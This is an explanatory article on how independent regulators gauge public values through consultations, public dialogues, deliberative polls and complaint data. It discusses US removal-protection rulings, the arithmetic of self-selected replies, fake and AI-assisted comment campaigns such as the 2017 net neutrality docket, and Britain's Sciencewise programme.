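# How independent regulators can learn what the public values: consultations, public dialogues, deliberative polls and complaint data

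## Why independent regulators need to find out what the public values

An independent regulator is a public body that makes binding decisions and that the law protects from day-to-day direction or dismissal by elected politicians. Political scientists call this protection insulation. These regulators set the prices that electricity networks may charge, rule on company mergers and set interest rates, and under several proposals one would also decide when a company may release a powerful AI model.

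Much of regulators' work is technical, but nearly every decision also depends on how much risk to accept for how much benefit, or on whose bills should rise to make someone else's water cleaner. People disagree about these questions for reasons that scientific evidence can't settle. A commissioner halfway through a seven-year term who badly misjudges the public's views on them will not lose office over it, as a politician might, and may never learn of the mistake.

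Regulators therefore use other ways to find out what the public values, mainly these four. An open consultation invites anyone to comment on a proposal. In a public dialogue, a small recruited group attends facilitated workshops to learn about an issue, discuss it with experts and give reasons for their views. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. Complaint data are records of the grievances people file with a regulator.

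### Why legislatures insulate regulators

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress set up in 1914 to police unfair competition, was the American model of an independent regulator for most of a century. No more than three of its five commissioners can belong to the same party. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and under the statute a president could remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", which did not include disagreeing with the president. The law firm Paul, Weiss defines an independent agency by this kind of statutory limit on the president's ability to remove its principal officers for political reasons.

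Legislatures give up control in this way partly to get expertise. Merger law and power-grid pricing take years to learn, and people who expect to leave with the next government have little reason to learn them. Legislatures also want to keep some decisions at a distance from party politics, so that a company's treatment does not depend on whether it has pleased the party in power.

An independent regulator can make a government's promises believable, which is known as credible commitment. Suppose a government wants a private company to build a power line that will take forty years to pay for itself. Once the line is built, the company cannot move it, and a minister facing an election will be tempted to cap the charges below cost. The company knows this and has little reason to trust a promise of fair treatment from someone who would gain by breaking it, so it either stays away or demands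 a high return to cover the risk. If a body that the minister cannot dismiss sets the charges, the promise becomes believable and the line gets built more cheaply. Similarly, if a government can cut interest rates before an election, people will not fully believe its promise of low inflation.

When a regulator is independent, the public loses the electoral signal, which is the information about what voters want that reaches decision-makers because voters can reward or remove them. This loss is inherent in independence. Insulation makes a regulator's commitments credible by weakening the pressure from the next election, but the regulator would also have learned from that pressure when voters objected.

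Ofgem, which regulates gas and electricity in Great Britain, reflects the usual British compromise between independence and ministerial control. An Act of Parliament lets the energy minister remove a member of its governing authority for incapacity or misbehaviour, but not for an unwelcome ruling on prices. Ministers may still publish a statement of their energy priorities, which Parliament must approve. Ofgem must have regard to these priorities, but this is a weaker duty than obeying an instruction and leaves it considerable room for its own judgement.

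### The American position since June 2026

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not allege inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Slaughter sued. The 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor* supported her case, because in it the Supreme Court had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal on other grounds.

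In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 on 29 June 2026 to strike down FTC commissioners' protection from removal and to overrule whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in one president, and that the FTC exercises this power when it writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in federal court. He concluded that the president must be able to remove anyone who wields the president's power, because only then do officials answer to the president and the president to the people. He also doubted that insulation had ever delivered what its defenders promised. Quoting an earlier opinion, he wrote that independent agencies are insulated "from the President" but "not from politics", since Congress tends to gain the influence that the president loses.

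Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, answered that for most of the nation's history Congress and presidents had together chosen to keep some functions, including nuclear energy, the money supply and workplace safety, at a distance from partisan politics. She argued that some decisions should depend on judgment and expertise as well as on who holds office.

The ruling covers only the FTC. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), advised Congress that dozens of other commissions have similar or identical protections against removal, and that the president can now likely dismiss their members without cause.

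The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is the exception. Its governors serve fourteen-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025, Trump tried to remove one governor, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. In *Trump v. Cook*, issued on the same day as *Slaughter*, the justices ruled 5–4 that the Federal Reserve's protection is constitutional, citing the independence of the national banks that Congress chartered in the country's early decades. They also held that a governor must have notice and a hearing before removal. The ruling was interim and left open whether the president had cause to remove Cook, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). A three-member White House committee is considering whether to recommend her dismissal. Her lawyers said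 in November that she would not appear before it in December, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

Neither judgment applies in Europe. In Britain, regulators' independence rests on ordinary statutes, which Parliament can change by a simple majority, while in the European Union it rests on treaties and directives that bind the member states. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Germany for setting the method of calculating energy network charges in government ordinances, when EU law reserved that choice to the independent regulator. Germany had argued that democratic legitimacy required an unbroken chain from the regulator back to parliament. A similar argument succeeded in the United States in 2026.

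*Slaughter* only partly solves the problem in the United States by letting an elected president dismiss commissioners. A presidential election gives each voter one choice among a handful of candidates to cover every issue, so the result cannot show whether the country would accept higher water bills for a stricter limit on a solvent. A commissioner whom the president can dismiss has a much clearer idea of what the president wants, but that may differ from what the public wants. Even Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, wrote that electoral accountability "is a good thing" but "cannot be the only thing".

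### The electoral signals that remain

Independent regulators have never been wholly cut off from elections. Voters' views reach them by several indirect routes, and can be lost in a different way on each.

Statutes are the most authoritative guide to what the public values, because elected legislators use them to set a regulator's aims. But those aims are often vague and old. One of the FTC's central tasks, for example, is to give content to a ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices, an idea that Roberts called startlingly abstract. A commissioner cannot learn from that wording whether today's public finds a particular subscription trap unfair.

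Appointments give regulators newer information about what the public values. In the United States the president nominates commissioners and the Senate must consent; in Britain ministers usually make the appointments. But this information arrives only when a seat falls vacant, and each appointee has views on hundreds of matters that nobody discussed at the confirmation.

Ministerial steers, such as Ofgem's statement of priorities, are more specific. The American counterpart is review by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which has vetted costly rules from ordinary executive agencies for decades. A 2025 order extended that review to many independent agencies, as Gorsuch noted in his Supreme Court opinion. A regulator learns the government's priorities from these steers, but it still has to guess how far the public shares them.

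Legislators can also change a regulator's budget or summon its heads to hearings. Regulators notice both, but a budget cut rarely comes with a usable explanation of which decision the legislators disliked, and hearings tend to follow scandals, so they give too much weight to whatever made the news.

Congress can still shape how commissions work. The Congressional Research Service lists quorum rules, which let the Senate stall a commission by refusing to confirm members, and supermajority voting, which would force a commission's majority to win over someone from the other party. It also notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the general procedural rules that Congress sets for agencies. These include the duty to publish a proposed rule and take public comment on it, so public consultation, the oldest of the four tools, survives *Slaughter* regardless of who can fire the regulators.

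### Facts and values in a pollution limit

A hypothetical but typical case shows why regulators need to know what the public values. Factories discharge a solvent into a river that supplies drinking water. The limit is 10 micrograms per litre, and toxicologists expect that level to cause six extra cancers a year among the people who drink the water. They expect three at 5 micrograms and one at 2 micrograms. Engineers estimate that lowering the limit from 10 to 5 would cost £12 million a year, and lowering it from 5 to 2 would cost a further £60 million a year.

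How many cancers each limit would prevent and how much it would cost are factual questions. The experts may be wrong about either, but more and better study would tend to correct them. The cost per cancer prevented is then a matter of arithmetic, and comes to £4 million for the move to 5 and £30 million for the move from 5 to 2.

Whether £30 million is too much is a value question, meaning one that facts cannot settle. The same case raises others. One is whether it matters that the cost would fall on the factories' customers all over the country, most of whom do not drink the water. Another is whether the money would do more good spent on something else, and whether that is the regulator's business. A third is whether the regulator should plan for three cancers or eight if toxicologists can say only that the number at 5 micrograms lies somewhere between zero and eight. That last choice is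 often hidden in a "safety factor" in a technical annex, where it looks like science.

Unelected officials currently settle value questions whenever they set a limit or leave an old one in place, though some critics hold that they should not settle such questions at all.

The case also shows why answers to "should the limit be 2?" are hard to interpret. One respondent may say yes because sparing two people a year seems worth £60 million, and another because they believe the solvent kills thousands. Both count as a yes, but only the first, who knows the figures, has told the regulator anything about values.

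### Three meanings of "the public interest"

Most regulators have a duty to act in the public interest, though the wording varies. "Public interest" has at least three meanings, which call for different methods.

"What the public values" can mean the sum of what people want now, given whatever they happen to know. An ordinary survey of a random sample measures this, and the opening questionnaire of a deliberative poll is such a survey. An open consultation does not, though news reports often treat the tally of replies as if it did.

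What the public values can mean its considered opinion, the view people hold after learning about an issue and hearing opposing arguments. A deliberative poll measures this in percentages with a closing questionnaire. A public dialogue has too few participants for percentages to mean much, but it shows the reasons they give for their views. The weakness of considered opinion as a guide is that most people never go through this process, so a regulator that follows it may make a decision that the public would support after a weekend studying the issue but does not support now.

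It can also mean protecting the people covered by the statute. The legislature has already decided whose interests count, and the regulator's job is to find out how those people are faring. Ofgem's principal objective, for example, is to protect existing and future energy consumers. Complaint data come closest to measuring this, because they record harm to identifiable people. Open consultations also help, since a firm or a patients' group can describe an effect that officials had not thought of. Neither tool covers future consumers, who cannot complain or respond to a consultation.

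"What the public values" can mean different things in a single decision. Households asked today may well prefer lower bills to a bigger grid. A sample of them might accept a modest rise in bills after spending two days with engineers. Ofgem's duty to future consumers might justify a larger rise than either group would choose. None of these findings would refute the others, so a regulator that reports that "the public" supports the plan should be able to say which one it means.

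### Representativeness, manipulability and the arithmetic of self-selection

How far a regulator can trust a method of learning what the public values depends on the method's representativeness and manipulability. Representativeness is how closely the participants match the whole public, both in who they are and in what they think. A consultation could attract the right proportions of women, pensioners and Scots even if only angry people responded. Manipulability is how easily an interested party or the sponsor can change the results. Even a survey with a perfect random sample is easy to manipulate if the sponsor writes slanted questions.

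Self-selection, in which people decide for themselves whether to respond, does the most to make responses unrepresentative. Suppose 20% of a public of 50 million oppose a proposal. If opponents care more, and one in 1,000 of them replies to the consultation compared with one in 10,000 of everyone else, the regulator receives 10,000 replies from opponents and 4,000 from everyone else.

| Group | People | Reply rate | Replies |
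|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Everyone else | 40 million | 1 in 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Total | 50 million | | 14,000 |

Of the 14,000 replies, 71% oppose a proposal that only 20% of the public opposes, even though nobody has lied or cheated.

Seeking more replies does not correct this bias if both groups' response rates rise by the same factor. If heavy advertising made everyone ten times as likely to respond, 100,000 opponents and 40,000 others would write in, and the share opposed would still be 71%. For groups of a given size, that share depends only on the ratio between their response rates, which would still be ten to one.

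Extra replies can make matters worse by making the wrong figure look more precise. The textbook margin of error is about 0.75 percentage points either way for 14,000 replies and about 0.25 for 140,000, but it assumes that respondents were chosen at random. A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to put opposition at 20%, give or take 2.5 points.

The regulator could correct for the distortion afterwards only if it knew how much more likely opponents were to reply than everyone else, and the replies don't show that. If opponents are equally likely to reply, 71% of the public is opposed. If they are two and a half times as likely, the public is split about evenly, and if they are ten times as likely, only about 20% is opposed. The 14,000 letters are consistent with all three possibilities, so the percentage is useless as an estimate of public opinion. The letters can still be informative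 in other ways, because people who bother to write may have more at stake and may know things the regulator does not.

Self-selection also makes a tool easy to manipulate. A lobby group that persuades another 10,000 opponents to write in, or one in every 5,000 members of the public, raises the share of responses opposed from 71% to 83%. Five random samples of 1,000 people would together include, on average, one of those 10,000.

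## Open consultations: who replies, and how replies are manufactured

Self-selection affects open consultations more than any other tool, but regulators hold them constantly, largely because the law requires it. A court can overturn a regulator's decision if the consultation behind it was handled carelessly.

### From proposal to courtroom

Americans call the procedure notice and comment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with its reasons and the main evidence behind them. It then asks anyone interested for "data, views, or arguments". The comment period usually lasts 30 to 60 days, and most agencies collect the replies through one website, Regulations.gov.

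When the consultation closes, officials sort the replies. They group identical letters, set aside those that are off topic, match the rest to the relevant clauses and list the separate points. A thousand letters may contain forty points. The agency then keeps, changes or drops each clause and publishes the final rule with a preamble that answers the points, often in the form "several commenters argued that the deadline was too short; we disagree because...".

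People harmed by the rule can sue. Judges then check whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence, explained its decision and answered the significant comments, not whether they would have chosen the same rule. If the agency did not do these things, they can strike the rule down as "arbitrary and capricious". Roughly, a comment is significant if it would, if true, give the agency a reason to change the rule. A comment that only says "I oppose this" does not qualify, however many people send it.

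In 2024, one such point led the Supreme Court to suspend, by 5–4, an Environmental Protection Agency plan to cut smog-forming pollution in 23 states. Commenters had asked whether the plan's limits would still make sense if some of those states dropped out. After the agency adopted the plan, lower-court orders took several states out. In *Ohio v. EPA*, the Court found that the agency had probably failed to give the commenters' question a reasoned answer.

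Agencies say that comments are evidence, not votes. According to the official tips on Regulations.gov, one well-supported comment often has more influence than a thousand form letters. One reason is that Congress has already told the agency what to weigh, such as cost or safety, so an agency that chose a limit because 60% of letters favoured it would be deciding on a ground missing from its statute. Another is that people choose whether to reply, which can turn a 20% minority into 71% of the replies.

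Britain has no single equivalent of the 1946 Act. Its courts hold public bodies to four requirements, known as the Gunning principles after a 1985 case: consult while the proposal can still change, give enough reasons for an intelligent reply, allow enough time, and consider the replies conscientiously. A regulator that meets all four can still decide against most of the people who replied.

### Who writes in

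*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest record of American commenters, with 42.3 million comments that people and organisations sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. The total is a poor guide to ordinary consultations because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, received 30.6 million of those comments, about 25 million of them on one proposal. Elsewhere, most rules attract little attention. Among clauses that drew any comment, the typical one drew two, while the average was about eight because a handful of clauses receive most of the comments.

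The team used a language model to label each commenter by type and each claim by its main concern, and found that different types of commenter raised very different concerns.

| Who commented | Most common concern | Next most common |
|---|---|---|
| Law firms | Legal authority (67.4%) | Economic cost (12.8%) |
| Industry | Economic cost (63.0%) | Scientific evidence (14.7%) |
| Labour unions | Safety (38.9%) | Economic cost (30.4%) |
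| Expert organisations | Public health (29.1%) | Economic cost (25.2%) |
| Advocacy groups | Environment (43.9%) | Public health (10.5%) |
| Individuals | Environment (34.8%) | Public health (20.2%) |

Companies and law firms write about the issues an agency can least easily ignore, such as costs and legal authority. The White House reviews costly rules against a cost-benefit test, and courts examine legal authority closely. The law professor Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for the result, in which well-resourced participants supply most of the material that officials must work through, and so shape the decision without bribing or bullying anyone. Individuals spread their claims over other topics, and only 0.2% of those claims concern scientific evidence. Still, the public's comments are better than their reputation. Nearly one in ten comments from individuals had technical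 content, such as a cited statute or a reference to a particular clause, compared with 30% of comments overall.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, compared about 30 rules with almost 1,700 comments on them. Agencies tended to move their final rules towards what business commenters wanted, but not towards what other commenters wanted. The rules were mostly obscure, and business was often the only organised interest to comment, so the finding may partly reflect a lack of competition from other groups.

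In a much larger study, Spangher and colleagues found agencies fairly open to persuasion. Officials agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with another 11% and disagreed with 35%. When an agency rewrote a clause, about 11% of the comments linked to it had their wording carried into the final text, compared with 26% for wholly new clauses. These figures make the process look a little more responsive than it was, because agencies rewrote only about 8% of the proposed clauses in the proceedings where the team could compare both versions, and left about half unchanged. Shared wording is also weak proof of influence, since an agency and a trade association may both have copied an industry standard.

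Officials usually can't tell which groups are missing from the replies to a consultation, because few agencies ask commenters their age or sex. The European Central Bank (ECB) did ask when it consulted the public, from October 2020 to January 2021, on a digital euro, an electronic form of cash that the bank itself would issue. The ECB's *Eurosystem report on the public consultation on a digital euro* (2021) covers 8,221 replies, which the ECB called a record for its consultations. Of the citizens who replied, 87% were men and 11% women. Nearly half of all replies came from Germany, where 4.6 people in every 100,000 took part, compared with 0.4 in Spain. A third of the professionals who responded worked in the technology industry.

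The ECB warned readers not to take the replies as the prevailing view of Europeans, and it declined to weight them. Privacy was the most popular feature, with 43% of respondents ranking it first. Giving women's replies several times the weight would barely have changed the result, because women were only slightly keener on privacy than men. Country mattered more, since fewer than a quarter of Italian and Portuguese respondents put privacy first. But weighting by census data cannot correct for who chooses to fill in an 18-question form about a currency that does not exist yet, and those who did may well have cared about privacy already. British officials had the same problem with open questionnaires on genetically modified crops and mitochondrial donation.

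The replies were still useful to the ECB as a list of considerations. Most respondents who valued privacy did not want anonymity, which fewer than one in ten of the citizens who replied favoured. Many suggested keeping only small, low-risk payments private, a distinction a designer can use whoever proposed it.

### From form letters to invented people

The ECB's respondents at least seem to have been who they said they were. Mass comment campaigns, which range from honest to criminal, add a further difficulty.

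Form letters are the least deceptive kind of manufactured reply. An advocacy group writes a text, its members sign it, and the agency receives thousands of nearly identical letters. The signers are real people who agree with the letter. At worst, officials assume that 50,000 signers each came up with the argument independently.

Paid recruitment goes a step further. A sponsor hires a firm to find signers, either by emailing likely supporters or by offering internet users a chance of a gift card. These signers are real people too, but they may have ticked a box only for a chance of the prize, and the sponsor's name often doesn't appear.

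A firm that uses borrowed identities skips the recruiting and puts real people's names and addresses on letters they have never seen. The names match public records, so the agency can't detect the fraud by checking them. Only the people named can expose it, and they seldom know about the letters.

The last form is the comment from an invented person, whose name and address a computer has generated. It is the most deceptive form because the commenter does not exist, though it is sometimes easier to detect than a borrowed identity, since the address may not exist either.

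Software that writes text makes all of these cheaper, and it was in use well before chatbots. All four appeared, or were at least promised, in the largest comment fraud that investigators have documented.

### The net neutrality docket of 2017

In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments, a record. An investigation by New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published in May 2021, found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021, Associated Press).

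| Source of the fake comments | Position on the rules | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Broadband for America, an industry group | Repeal | 8.5 million |
| A 19-year-old student in California | Keep | 7.7 million |
| Unidentified | Keep | 1.6 million |
| Total | | 17.8 million |

Slightly more of the fake comments supported the rules than opposed them, so industry was not the only source. The student used automated software and made up the names, while Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents a comment. According to internal documents that the investigators obtained, the industry campaign wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

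Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that Broadband for America hired six lead generators, companies that collect people's details for marketers, to solicit comments with prizes such as gift cards. The lead generators instead used names they already held and fabricated the consent. According to ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake*, one contractor used names and addresses that had been stolen in a data breach and dumped online. Another used a text-generation program to produce more than a million comments. Organisers at Broadband for America discussed warning signs of fraud and ignored them. The attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies themselves had direct knowledge of the fraud, and so concluded that they had not broken New York law.

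Three of the lead generators paid a total of $4.4 million. The New York State Office of the Attorney General's *New York Attorney General James Secures $615,000 from Companies* later announced a settlement with three more. Together the suppliers paid rather more than the campaign had cost, but the group that commissioned it paid nothing in these settlements. Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* reports that three of the firms had worked on more than 100 other campaigns, and that the fraud had put another million fake comments into rulemakings outside the FCC.

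Pai's commission voted 3–2 for repeal in December 2017. He had proposed the repeal himself, and there is no evidence that the 8.5 million forged letters persuaded him of it. In its final order, the FCC unusually cited individual comments by number, and Cassandra Handan-Nader later traced about 1,200 links between those comments and the agency's answers. Officials read the detailed filings, as the law required, and the millions of duplicates had little bearing on their reasoning.

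The forgeries did damage the docket's other use, as a rough guide to what worries people. About four million genuine comments were mixed in with the fakes. Ryan Singel, a Stanford researcher, removed the duplicates and form letters in *Filtering Out the Bots* (2018) and found that 99.7% of the remaining 800,000 or so comments opposed repeal. That figure covers only people angry enough to write their own comment. It shows that almost none of them defended repeal, but it cannot show what share of Americans would have kept the rules.

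### The South Coast vote of 2025

In a smaller consultation in California, a flood of comments arrived just before the vote, and the decision-makers were less insulated from political pressure. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its 13 board members are local politicians and appointees. In June 2025 they considered two rules to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electricity. Manufacturers would have had to meet rising sales targets for electric models, reaching 90% by 2036, and pay a fee on each gas appliance. Staff had spent nearly two years on the rules and estimated that they would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

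Proposed rules at South Coast drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition, compared with the handful of comments that agenda items there usually draw. The board rejected the rules 7–5 and sent them back to a committee.

The Los Angeles Times investigated the emails in February 2026, and Government Technology reprinted its report as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Most of the emails had come through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertised itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, and he did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid.

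South Coast's staff had already become suspicious. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own staff had written, and that several messages from a single CiviClick address appeared under different people's names. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a letter, and the other three knew nothing about it.

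The three denials do not prove that the campaign was fake, though much of the later commentary treats them as proof. Staff contacted fewer than 1% of the senders and heard back from 3% of those. Even if the five who replied were a random draw from all 20,000, three denials would be compatible with a true rate of forgery anywhere between about 15% and 95%. They were hardly a random draw, since someone who gets a puzzling message about an email they never sent has more reason to answer than someone who remembers sending it. The check does establish that at least three people said the agency had received letters in their names without their knowledge, which is serious. South Coast said that it could reach no definitive conclusion about the batch.

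There is also no proof that AI wrote any of the letters. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denied to Takemura that the firm had used AI in this campaign but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. He had earlier told a trade magazine that the company reached the total by contacting more than half a million people on its database of advocates. A Sierra Club adviser who had supported the rules said he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. If Clevinger is right, the campaign was mostly paid recruitment, with some letters sent in other people's names.

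Nobody has established that the emails changed the vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that they almost certainly influenced it, and Klink, advertising his services in a sponsored article, claimed they had made "a massive difference in turning the tide". But the board was also under other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Almost 40 local governments and 100 business and community groups had come out against the rules, some at the gas company's urging. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about cost. Two members changing sides would have reversed the vote, so even a modest influence from the emails could have decided it, but they may have had no effect.

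Similar stories have followed elsewhere. In North Carolina in 2025, two county commissioners replied to constituents who had apparently written in favour of a gas pipeline, but the constituents did not know what the commissioners were talking about. At least ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area said emails to the regional air board had been sent in their names without their consent, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The platform in that case, Speak4, also advertises AI.

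### What California did about it

Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate South Coast in February 2026, and state lawmakers joined them in March. Neither office had opened a formal investigation when Takemura reported on the case that month.

The legislature moved faster, and on 30 September 2026 the governor signed SB 1159, which should take effect on 1 January 2027. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), an AI system does not count as a "person" or "member of the public" for the purposes of commenting, requesting records or speaking at meetings. The act also makes it illegal to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. People may still use AI to prepare their own comments if they send no more than an ordinary person plausibly would.

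The bill's effect on a case like South Coast is doubtful. Its ban on impersonation applies only to people who use AI, and CiviClick says it used none. Officials may check submissions with the detection tools that AI companies must provide under another Californian law. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1159* (2026), describes those tools as covering audio, images and video, and nearly all public comments are text. The committee's staff also pointed out that no agency was treating AI systems as people in the first place.

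A second act, AB 1736, which the governor signed in July, is closer to the conduct at issue. California already banned lobbyists from faking public support or using people's names without permission. The new act extends the ban to companies that employ lobbyists, whether or not AI is involved (GovBuddy, *AB 1736*, 2026). But the California State Assembly (2026) summarises it as covering messages to state officials, which may exclude those sent to a regional board.

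### What each defence costs genuine commenters

Agencies can protect a docket by checking who the commenters are. The lightest checks ask for a postcode or send a confirmation email, and the strictest require proof of identity before anyone can submit. South Coast is considering a secure portal and some form of human verification. A strict check would stop comments from invented people and most comments sent under borrowed identities, but not paid recruitment, where the signers are real.

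Requiring proof of identity would also keep out people the agency would like to hear from. Some would not trust a regulator with their documents, and others would give up halfway. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that opposed SB 1159, noted that Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias, and that officials could hardly find out who is human without invading people's privacy. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare an awkward critic a machine. Checking afterwards could also shut out genuine commenters. If South Coast had discarded every letter whose sender failed to confirm it, it would have thrown out 170 of the 172 it looked into, including any from real people who ignored an unexpected email. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the Sierra Club's Dylan Plummer worries that fakes make all comments less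 credible while the guardrails against them discourage real ones.

Duplicate detection requires nothing from the commenter. Software cuts each letter into short overlapping runs of words, converts these into numbers and keeps a small selection as a fingerprint. It groups letters with nearly identical fingerprints, and officials read one letter from each group and answer its argument once. This works well for form letters, but if a woman signs a standard letter and adds two sentences about her son's asthma, the software may group her letter with the rest and nobody will read her addition. The method also depends on repeated wording. A language model can write the same complaint 20,000 times without repeating a phrase, and CiviClick's website offers custom letters in place of the usual repetitive ones.

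The third defence is to weigh arguments and ignore numbers. Officials who do this have little reason to care who sent a letter or how many copies arrived, so in principle flooding a consultation gains nothing. American law already expects this approach, but it disadvantages people without lawyers. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), an essay on AI and government, describes notice and comment as the territory of repeat players who can afford to engage with the technical detail, and asks how an agency should weigh "a heartfelt but naïve letter" against an expert critique. The legal scholar Nina Mendelson has argued that agencies should take the mass of individual comments seriously as expressions of democratic preference. On a pure value question she has a point, because an economist's view about how much risk is worth bearing deserves no more weight than a bus driver's. But the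 bus drivers who write in are still a self-selected few, so it is better to record the values people express and use a random sample to find out how common they are.

### AI as commenter and as clerk

AI could reduce some of the letter-writers' disadvantage. A person with a disability, or with no time to read a 300-page proposal, can now use it to write a competent comment in an evening. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* describes a further step, still only a proposal, in which agencies themselves offer an AI guide that explains the rule in ordinary language and then helps users work out how it affects them and what evidence they have.

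Writing to an agency used to take effort, so a letter was at least a sign that somebody cared. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator behind SB 1159, told Planning Magazine that when AI cuts the effort to zero he can no longer tell what matters to the public. Regulators who rely on complaints have a similar problem now that software can file those too. Some federal agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report that Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quoted in June.

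Comments that a model writes with little human direction also differ from the ones people write. Spangher and colleagues gave five models real proposals from 558 proceedings, asked for feedback and compared it with the comments people had sent. The models imitated the style well, but only 18–30% of their claims matched a point that some human had made. Their comments were spread evenly over nearly the whole proposal, while people concentrated on a few clauses. Only 5% of claims from GPT-5 mini, one of the five models, opposed the proposal outright, against 30% of human claims, and fewer than 1% drew on experience, against 6%. An agency that received mostly machine-drafted letters would get the impression that the public was politer and more interested in procedure than it is.

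The models also agreed with some groups of commenters more than others. Where a model and a real commenter addressed the same point, the older GPT-4o mini agreed with government commenters 68% of the time and with labour unions 38%. This matters if officials use a model to predict how the public will react to a proposal. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, which agreed with industry 68% of the time and with unions 61%. The skew may be smaller still in newer models, but the study did not test them.

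At least seven federal agencies say that they use AI to help analyse comments. Such a tool should be able to find the comments that an agency needs to answer, and Handan-Nader's 1,200 links from the net neutrality docket can be used to test this. Spangher and colleagues built a system that first retrieves the claims closest in meaning to each of the agency's responses, then scores the pairs with a small trained model, and finally uses a larger language model to judge every pair above a threshold. It recovered 88% of the known links and found about nine times as many others, since officials often answer "many commenters" without naming any.

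Those are good results for research, but they might alarm a lawyer at an agency. Missing 12% of the links is tolerable in a study of ten years of rulemaking, but a single significant comment that goes unanswered can bring down a rule, as happened to the smog plan. Performance also varied between agencies. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the small trained model scored between 0.73 and 0.81 at the aviation regulator and three other agencies, and below 0.1 at six, including the Food and Drug Administration. The scores for those six are rough, because each had at most 25 confirmed examples to test against. They still suggest that an agency should test a tool on its own past dockets before trusting it, and keep people reading whatever the tool sets aside.

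### What gets through a flood

New facts and arguments are the part of a consultation least affected by manufactured replies. If a small firm writes that the proposed test method destroys its product, officials can try the method. They do not need to know whether the writer is popular, paid or even human, and 20,000 hostile emails on either side would not change the result. This is why the FCC could still write a reasoned order after receiving 18 million forged comments.

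Objector, a British AI service, already scans planning applications, ranks the possible grounds for objection and drafts the letters. If thousands of people used something similar on a proposed rule, an agency could face thousands of distinct, plausible arguments, and officials would have to check each one in case it was significant. This would be harder to deal with than the flood of comments in 2017, because there would be no duplicates to group together and much of the material might be correct.

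Fake replies undermine testimony more than argument, because testimony is useful only if the person giving it is real. Suppose a commenter writes that she stopped using her gas heater because of her son's asthma and would gladly pay more for an electric one. If she exists, officials learn about both the harm and what she thinks is worth paying to avoid it, but an open consultation gives them no easy way to check.

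## Public dialogue programmes: small groups that give reasons

In a public dialogue, a regulator invites people to meet and discuss an issue. The organiser picks the participants, so the regulator knows they are real people and nobody can flood the process with emails. A facilitator can ask each person why they hold a view, whether they would still hold it if the bill doubled, and what they would give up for a benefit such as cleaner air. However, very few people take part, and whoever pays for the dialogue controls most of what they discuss.

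### Sciencewise

The British government has supported public dialogues on science and technology through the Sciencewise programme since 2004. Pallett (2019), in *The new evidence-based policy*, traces the programme to scandals such as BSE, the cattle disease that reached people through beef. After those scandals, a House of Lords committee called for a two-way conversation with the public instead of one-way explanation.

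The science ministry funds the programme through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. A department, regulator or research council with a decision to make can apply for up to half the cost of a dialogue and the help of a specialist adviser, according to the programme's director in *Sciencewise* (Weeks, 2026). The charity Involve is running the programme from July 2024 to June 2030 for £2.4 million, according to UKRI's *Sciencewise Programme Management* (2024). The programme has supported more than 70 dialogues so far, and Involve's *How much does a public dialogue cost?* puts the cost of each at £200,000 to £450,000.

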